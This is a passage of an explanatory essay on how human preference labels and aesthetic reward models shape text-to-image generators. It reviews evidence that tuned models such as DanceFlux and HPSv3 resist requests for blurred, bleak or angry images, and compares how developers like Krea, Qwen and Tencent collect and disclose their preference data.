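This history suggests where the predictor's bias came from but doesn't prove it, because Taylor and colleagues didn't retrain the predictor without the contest photographs or with ratings from other people. CLIP may also contribute, since the predictor can only use the features CLIP records.

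### Raters, images or CLIP?

CLIP's share of a bias is the easiest to estimate, because researchers can test CLIP in the same way. CLIP accounts for most of PickScore's slight lean towards women and almost none of HPSv2.0's lean towards men. In the noise experiments, CLIP turned 36.2% of non-White subjects White and HPS turned 89.2%, so CLIP could account for a substantial part of HPS's effect, but not most of it. The LAION predictor has no such baseline, because CLIP doesn't give images an aesthetic score by itself.

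The bias that remains after subtracting CLIP's comes from the preference data, but not necessarily from the raters' taste. HPDv2 mixes images from weak and strong generators with real photographs. If the better pictures of people cycling or fishing happened to show men more often, annotators who cared only about quality would choose more men, and HPSv2.0 could learn to give men higher scores. The selection of images may also reflect earlier people's tastes. Stable Diffusion made many of the images in these datasets, and its early versions were trained on pictures that the LAION predictor scored highly, so the photography contest's voters had some influence on what later annotators could choose from.

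Comparing HPDv2 with Pick-a-Pic doesn't separate these causes, because the annotators, prompts and images all differ. A better test could use Cai and colleagues' 2.94 million image pairs, each showing a man and a woman doing the same thing, with a prompt that fits both. A rule supplied every label, so the test would still need human votes. A few thousand from paid annotators, and as many from app users, would show whether either group prefers one gender when the prompts and images are the same.

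## What released image generators show

Anyone can send the same prompt to several released generators and compare the images. Most prompts reveal little about taste, because a user who asks for a sunset is usually happy with a pretty one. Prompts are more informative when they request something most raters would mark down, because a generator then can't both follow the request and make a conventionally attractive image.

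### Prompts for blur, harsh colours and bleak moods

In their ICML paper *Position*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) built 300 such prompts from COCO captions. For each caption, they randomly picked two to four of 12 visual qualities, including lighting, colour, detail and emotion. A Qwen language model then worked in descriptions of what a bad rating means for each chosen quality, taken from the guidelines for VisionReward, a dataset of detailed image ratings. An ordinary scene became a request for, for example, heavy blur and a hostile mood. The researchers call such looks "wide-spectrum aesthetics", a term that covers deliberate choices but not accidental errors or unsafe content.

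Ten generators each made one image from the original caption and one from the rewritten caption. The Qwen model then judged which of the two better matched the rewritten caption, and its ratings agreed closely with people's (a weighted κ of 0.80). A generator succeeded if the second image matched the rewritten caption even slightly better than the first. DanceFlux, a version of FLUX.1-dev tuned with HPSv2.1 and CLIP as rewards, still failed about 64% of the time.

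The table shows how far the scores fell between the first image and the second. HPSv3 scored both against the original caption, so a large fall means the second image had much less conventional appeal. The last column comes from a smaller model that Guo and colleagues trained on VisionReward to rate only the qualities named in the request.

| Generator | Tuning | Fall in HPSv3 score | Fall on the requested qualities |
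|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | Starting point for the next two | 3.2 | 1.09 |
| DanceFlux | HPSv2.1 and CLIP | 1.1 | 0.67 |
| PrefFlux | Pref-GRPO | 2.8 | 1.03 |
| FLUX.1 Krea | One team's taste, from a rawer FLUX model | 4.4 | 1.30 |
| SDXL | Base model | 4.0 | 1.14 |
| Playground 2.5 | Strongly tuned for aesthetics | 4.2 | 1.20 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Starting point for the next two | 5.2 | 1.31 |
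| With GenEval | Prompt-following | 4.9 | 1.26 |
| With PickScore | App users' preferences | 2.8 | 1.12 |
| Nano Banana | Closed Google model | 9.4 | 3.26 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that tuning for general taste conflicts with following instructions, but the three models they tested for this gave different results. DanceFlux did worse than FLUX.1-dev on every measure. The PickScore version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 made prettier images than its base model when asked for ugly ones, but its success rate was not significantly lower (p = 0.57). It seems to have changed its images in the requested direction, but by less. Playground succeeded significantly less often than SDXL, although its scores fell slightly more. They attribute the larger fall to the high quality of Playground's ordinary images.

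A second test used 30 prompts with a blank for the emotion on a person's face. BLIP, an older network that matches images with text, scored how well each face showed the requested emotion. DanceFlux scored higher than FLUX.1-dev on happy faces (0.61 against 0.50) but much lower on angry ones (0.27 against 0.51), and lower on fearful and sad ones. Since DanceFlux is FLUX.1-dev with extra tuning, this is good evidence that the tuning caused the drops. The finding can't be extended to human labels in general, because the tuning used one reward model and one training recipe.

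### Reward models on the same requests

Guo and colleagues also gave reward models the rewritten caption and both images. They excluded ties and measured how often each reward model gave the higher score to the image the Qwen judge had chosen.

| Scorer | Source of its preference labels | Agreed with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP | None | 96.5% |
| CLIP | None | 91.3% |
| PickScore | App users | 85.1% |
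| HPS (first version) | App users | 83.5% |
| ImageReward | Paid annotators | 76.2% |
| MPS | Paid annotators | 70.6% |
| HPSv2.1 | Unreleased dataset | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | Paid annotators and app users | 38.1% |

The image generated from the rewritten caption was nearly always the right answer, so HPSv3 favoured the conventionally attractive picture in roughly 62% of pairs. Several of these reward models started from CLIP or BLIP. Both networks handled the captions well, so the reward models probably lost some of this ability during preference training.

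The two models trained only on app users' choices did better than the others. A plausible reason is that app users judged images against their own requests, while HPDv2's annotators had guidelines that put appeal first. But the reward models also differ in their images and networks, and six models are too few to separate these causes. Although PickScore did well here, training Stable Diffusion 3.5 with it made the generator less likely to produce unattractive images. A reward model can rank most pairs correctly and still push a generator towards prettiness, because GRPO compares images from the same prompt, which may differ mainly in polish.

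The emotion results are starker. The researchers made pictures of happy people with Nano Banana, then edited only the expression to match a prompt for a negative emotion. They tested how often reward models picked the edited picture over the happy one for that prompt. HPSv3 picked correctly 19% of the time for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. The figures were 70%, 64% and 88% for HPSv2, and 96%, 79% and 95% for BLIP.

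### Grainy photographs and famous paintings

Generated images might be poor examples of deliberate ugliness, so Guo and colleagues then used 2,928 photographs with intentional blur, grain, odd exposure and similar effects. The photographs came from AVA, a collection drawn from the photography contest site whose votes also trained the LAION aesthetic predictor. For each photograph, a generator called Z-Image Turbo made a clean picture from a caption that left out the effect. HPSv3 then scored both images against a caption that included the effect.

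The clean pictures scored 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 15. For photographs that imitate worn or damaged film, the gap was 13.2 points. Some of the gap may reflect a preference for Z-Image's style, because *Z-Image* (2025) describes tuning the generator with a reward for aesthetic quality. Comparing each grainy photograph with a clean photograph of the same subject would avoid this problem.

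Paintings also scored low. HPSv3 gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* 5.23, while generated images considered highly aesthetic typically get 10 to 15. About 10,000 paintings from an art dataset averaged 5.86, which would have ranked tenth of 12 on HPSv3's own leaderboard of generators in August 2025. BLIP matched the paintings to their captions almost perfectly, so their content was not hard to recognise.

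These averages are weaker evidence than the photographs. Reward-model scores are comparable only between images for the same prompt, and the paintings had different captions from the leaderboard images. A fairer test would compare each painting's score with that of an image generated from the same caption.

### Whose taste should decide?

Guo and colleagues accept that a generator may follow popular taste when a prompt leaves the look open, but object when it does so after the user has asked for something else. They argue that the average rater is an imaginary person, and that a tool that serves this person makes real users adapt to the tool. They call this "reversed alignment" and cite HPDv3's screening, which removed disputed pairs, as a case where unusual preferences disappeared before training began.

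They also borrow the idea of "value capture" from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in which a simple number, such as a step count, replaces a richer goal in people's thinking. In the same way, a developer who sets out to make beautiful pictures ends up making pictures that get high reward scores.

One reply is that a pleasing default suits most people, and that blur and bad lighting usually are faults. Someone who types "my dog on the beach" doesn't want motion blur. Guo and colleagues answer that only one of their 12 qualities, clarity, could reasonably involve a technical flaw, and that photographers use even blur on purpose. They add that Nano Banana makes both polished and deliberately ugly images, so a model can support the second kind without getting worse at the first. That is a fair point about what is possible, but it doesn't show what resources a smaller developer would need to do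 the same.

Preference tuning can improve both prompt following and aesthetics. On GenEval, which checks objects, counts, colours and positions, *Qwen-Image Technical Report* gives a score of 0.87 before reinforcement learning and 0.91 after it. For Qwen-Image-2.0, Xu and colleagues report that tuning raised the alignment score from 57.6 to 59.3 and the aesthetics score from 57.1 to 58.7 on their team's benchmark. But the 2.0 version had a separate reward for matching the prompt, and GenEval doesn't test whether a model will make an ugly picture when asked.

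Training for aesthetics can make images match the prompt less closely if the reward gives too little weight to the prompt. *POET* (2025) describes training a language model to rewrite prompts before they reach the generator. Adding an aesthetics reward raised the aesthetics score from 0.476 to 0.818 but cut alignment from 0.561 to 0.424, apparently because the rewritten prompts added objects and decoration that drew attention from the main subject. DanceFlux had CLIP as a second reward and still failed to follow many requests, so adding a reward for matching the prompt is not always enough.

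An experiment could settle part of the disagreement. A developer could tune one base model several times, varying only the weight on prompt-following and whether the training prompts include requests for unfashionable looks. People would then judge two sets of images, one from short prompts that leave the style open and one from their own explicit requests. If some version satisfied people on both, the fault would lie in the mix of rewards and prompts, and an averaged taste would be harmless as a default. If every gain on short prompts made results on explicit requests worse, Guo and colleagues would have a much stronger case, and it would matter how many users make such requests.

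### The case for one consistent taste

Krea, which makes image tools for designers, objects to averaging people's tastes even for the default style. It released FLUX.1 Krea in July 2025 to avoid the "AI look" of waxy skin, bright light and blurred backgrounds. In its launch post, quoted in *the rise of opinionated models* (2025), Krea argues that more data from more people helps with anatomy, lettering and following the prompt, because these have a right answer. For aesthetics, the team considers it "almost adversarial to mix different aesthetic tastes together". A model trained on the choices of one user who loves high-fashion photography and another who loves minimalist drawings leans too weakly toward either style to please anyone.

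The arithmetic of pooled votes supports the point about weak average preferences. But GRPO can still push a generator strongly towards the majority's style. This satisfies the majority but not the minority, which is a different problem from the one Krea describes.

The team also blamed shared scoring tools, finding that the LAION aesthetic predictor gave higher scores to images that showed women, had blurry backgrounds or soft textures, or were bright. The higher scores for women match the audit by Taylor and colleagues.

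Krea tuned FLUX.1 Krea with internal preference labels. According to Weights & Biases' *Krea releases the open weights for FLUX.1 Krea*, the team found that carefully chosen datasets of under a million images worked better than large mixed ones, and that training on public preference sets pushed models toward symmetry, soft texture and bland composition. "Under a million" is a loose limit, since the public Pick-a-Pic dataset has about 851,000 pairs. Consistent with the complaint about soft texture, Chen and colleagues found that training on preference pairs often made images smoother without making them more realistic overall.

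The model's distinctive taste doesn't seem to have reduced its broad appeal. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* reports that the model beat earlier open models in human preference tests and matched the company's own closed FLUX1.1 [pro]. Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX models, has an interest in the result. If the result holds up, it complicates Krea's argument, because pooled votes favoured a model that Krea had tuned to avoid pooled taste. FLUX.1 Krea also did best among the FLUX models in most of Guo and colleagues' tests. They suggest this is because it started from a version with less prior tuning, or because its own tuning was light or followed a less general taste.

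Krea changed its approach for its next model. *Krea 2 Technical Report*, by Lee, Millon and colleagues, describes a first round of preference tuning on synthetic pairs and a second that used only human labels. In-house annotators who knew the model's strengths and quirks supplied those labels. The team then trained an aesthetic reward model on the preference data and used it alongside rewards for prompt-following, lettering and correct anatomy.

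Two of the Krea team's problems are relevant to other image generators. DPO often made the model less likely to produce either image in a pair, with the rejected image's likelihood falling faster. This lowers the loss but pulls the generator away from its original training, and the team saw fine-grained artefacts as a result. The second problem was in a language model that expands short prompts into detailed ones. When image rewards dominated, it settled on one safe style. The team had to reward visual variety throughout training, because variety collapsed when that reward became too small.

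### What technical reports disclose

Several developers describe their labelling in some detail. For Qwen-Image, annotators chose the best and worst of several images for each prompt, or marked them all unsatisfactory. If the prompt came with a reference image, annotators could reject the generated image that differed most from it. *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes a team that scored six images per prompt from 1 to 5. The developers discarded images that scored 3 and paired high-scoring images with low-scoring ones, which makes the labels clearer but removes finer distinctions. *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) also describes DPO on human-labelled pairs.

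Z-Image's developers used DPO only for qualities that can be checked objectively. A multimodal model and human annotators produced the preference pairs together, which the developers found faster and more consistent than human work alone. Their reward model assesses prompt-following, aesthetics and whether an image looks AI-generated. For prompt-following, people clicked on the parts of the prompt that the image had missed.

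Of these reports, Tencent's *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) gives the least detail about the source of its preference labels. It describes training on "an extensive corpus of paired data" and then with proprietary reward models, but doesn't state whether people, an AI judge or both labelled the pairs, or what data the reward models were trained on.

Developers often describe the people who test a finished model more fully than the people whose labels helped train it. Tencent reports that more than 100 professional evaluators compared HunyuanImage 3.0 with its rivals. The Qwen team says its own voting site had over 200 evaluators, but describes the people who labeled its DPO data only as human annotators. For Qwen-Image-2.0, 80 professional artists provided the labels used to train the automatic judge for testing, but Xu and colleagues don't give the number or background of the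 annotators for the reward models.

Scoring rules can reveal more than the number of annotators. *JoyAI-Image* (2026) describes how people selected images for fine-tuning, before any preference training. Aesthetics counted for 50% of the score, information density for 30% and purity of style for 20%. An aesthetics score of 4, labelled "outstanding", required "professional stock or post-processed quality". Annotators were expected to give 10% to 30% of images a 4 or 5. A generator trained on images selected this way will lean towards stock photography, even if nobody compares its outputs.

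Qwen-Image-2.0 was trained with an explicit reward for good-looking people. Its portrait annotators rated facial attractiveness along with the realism of skin and hair, and the reward had extra weight for portrait prompts. Mannering and colleagues had treated attractiveness as a bias in labels meant to measure something else. Qwen's developers chose to reward it, so correcting the reward model for attractiveness would defeat its purpose. The published scores don't show whether the generator can still draw a plain face on request.

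### Models tuned to one person

If pooling users' tastes is the problem, a developer could model each user's taste separately. One way is to train a personal reward model, which scores images as that user would. Another is to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a frozen generator, which changes the images directly. Guo and colleagues mention earlier work on user-specific adapters but say it didn't cover deliberately degraded images.

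The main obstacle to learning one user's taste is collecting enough labels. Suppose a user prefers painterly images to photographic ones 70% of the time. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing this from no preference, at the usual 5% false-positive rate, a developer needs about 47 choices between images that differ only in that respect. The Pick-a-Pic users behind PickScore made about 133 choices each on average, between images that differed in many ways. That is enough to learn a few broad traits, but not a detailed taste. A model that starts from other people's preferences could need fewer labels, because it only has to match the user to known tastes.

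This rough calculation is no substitute for measuring how accuracy grows with each new label. *Personalize at Test Time* covers only the most active Pick-a-Pic users, so its results may not apply to someone who has made ten choices.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Instant Preference Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, avoid collecting comparisons altogether. The user supplies one picture they like, and a multimodal model lists keywords for its style, mood, theme and visual elements. The model uses them to write a more detailed prompt. The system then adds the keywords to the prompt's numerical representation:

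P = T(prompt) + α · Proj⊥( T(keywords) )

T is the text encoder, and α, set to 0.7, controls the strength. Proj⊥ keeps only the part of the encoded keywords that is perpendicular to the encoded prompt, so the keywords neither strengthen nor cancel what the prompt already specifies. The system needs no training, and in the paper's tests it outperformed earlier methods on automatic measures and with human judges.

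A single picture can't show why someone likes it. Li and colleagues present as a success an image that took both a grey palette and broken cars from its reference picture. Lee and colleagues, who built a similar feature for Krea 2, count copying the reference's subject matter in this way as one of their most common failures. Li and colleagues' method also works through words, so it would probably do little for a generator like DanceFlux, which already ignores words such as "angry".

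Personalisation doesn't fully answer Guo and colleagues either. A wedding photographer might need one bleak, grainy picture without usually liking such pictures. A model of the photographer's past choices would steer the image away from the request, just as a model of average taste would.

### Why released models are hard to compare

Released generators differ in much more than their preference data. FLUX.1 Krea and FLUX.1-dev had different starting points, fine-tuning images and preference labels. Tencent filtered HunyuanImage 3.0's original training images with an aesthetics model based on its artists' criteria for colour, light and composition, so those artists' taste shaped the generator before preference tuning began. Krea used quality scores only to drop extremely poor images, because softness or blur can be intentional. Two generators whose training images were filtered differently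 could therefore respond differently to a request for blur, even if they later learned from identical preference labels.

Training settings can also change style. Classifier-free guidance strengthens a prompt's influence by comparing the generator's predictions with and without it. When Xu and colleagues left it out of reinforcement learning entirely, reward scores kept rising while the generator lost its command of particular styles and of celebrities' faces. Using guidance only to generate the training images prevented this. An outsider who saw only the first version might have blamed the annotators. (Krea's team trained without guidance by choice, so the effect may depend on the model.)

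Commercial services add steps around the generator that also affect the images users see. A prompt expander like Krea 2's can insert a style before the generator receives the request, and a safety filter that blocks disturbing images can be mistaken for a bias in the generator toward cheerful ones. When Nano Banana returned no image, Guo and colleagues retried until it did, so their results don't show how often a single request returns nothing.
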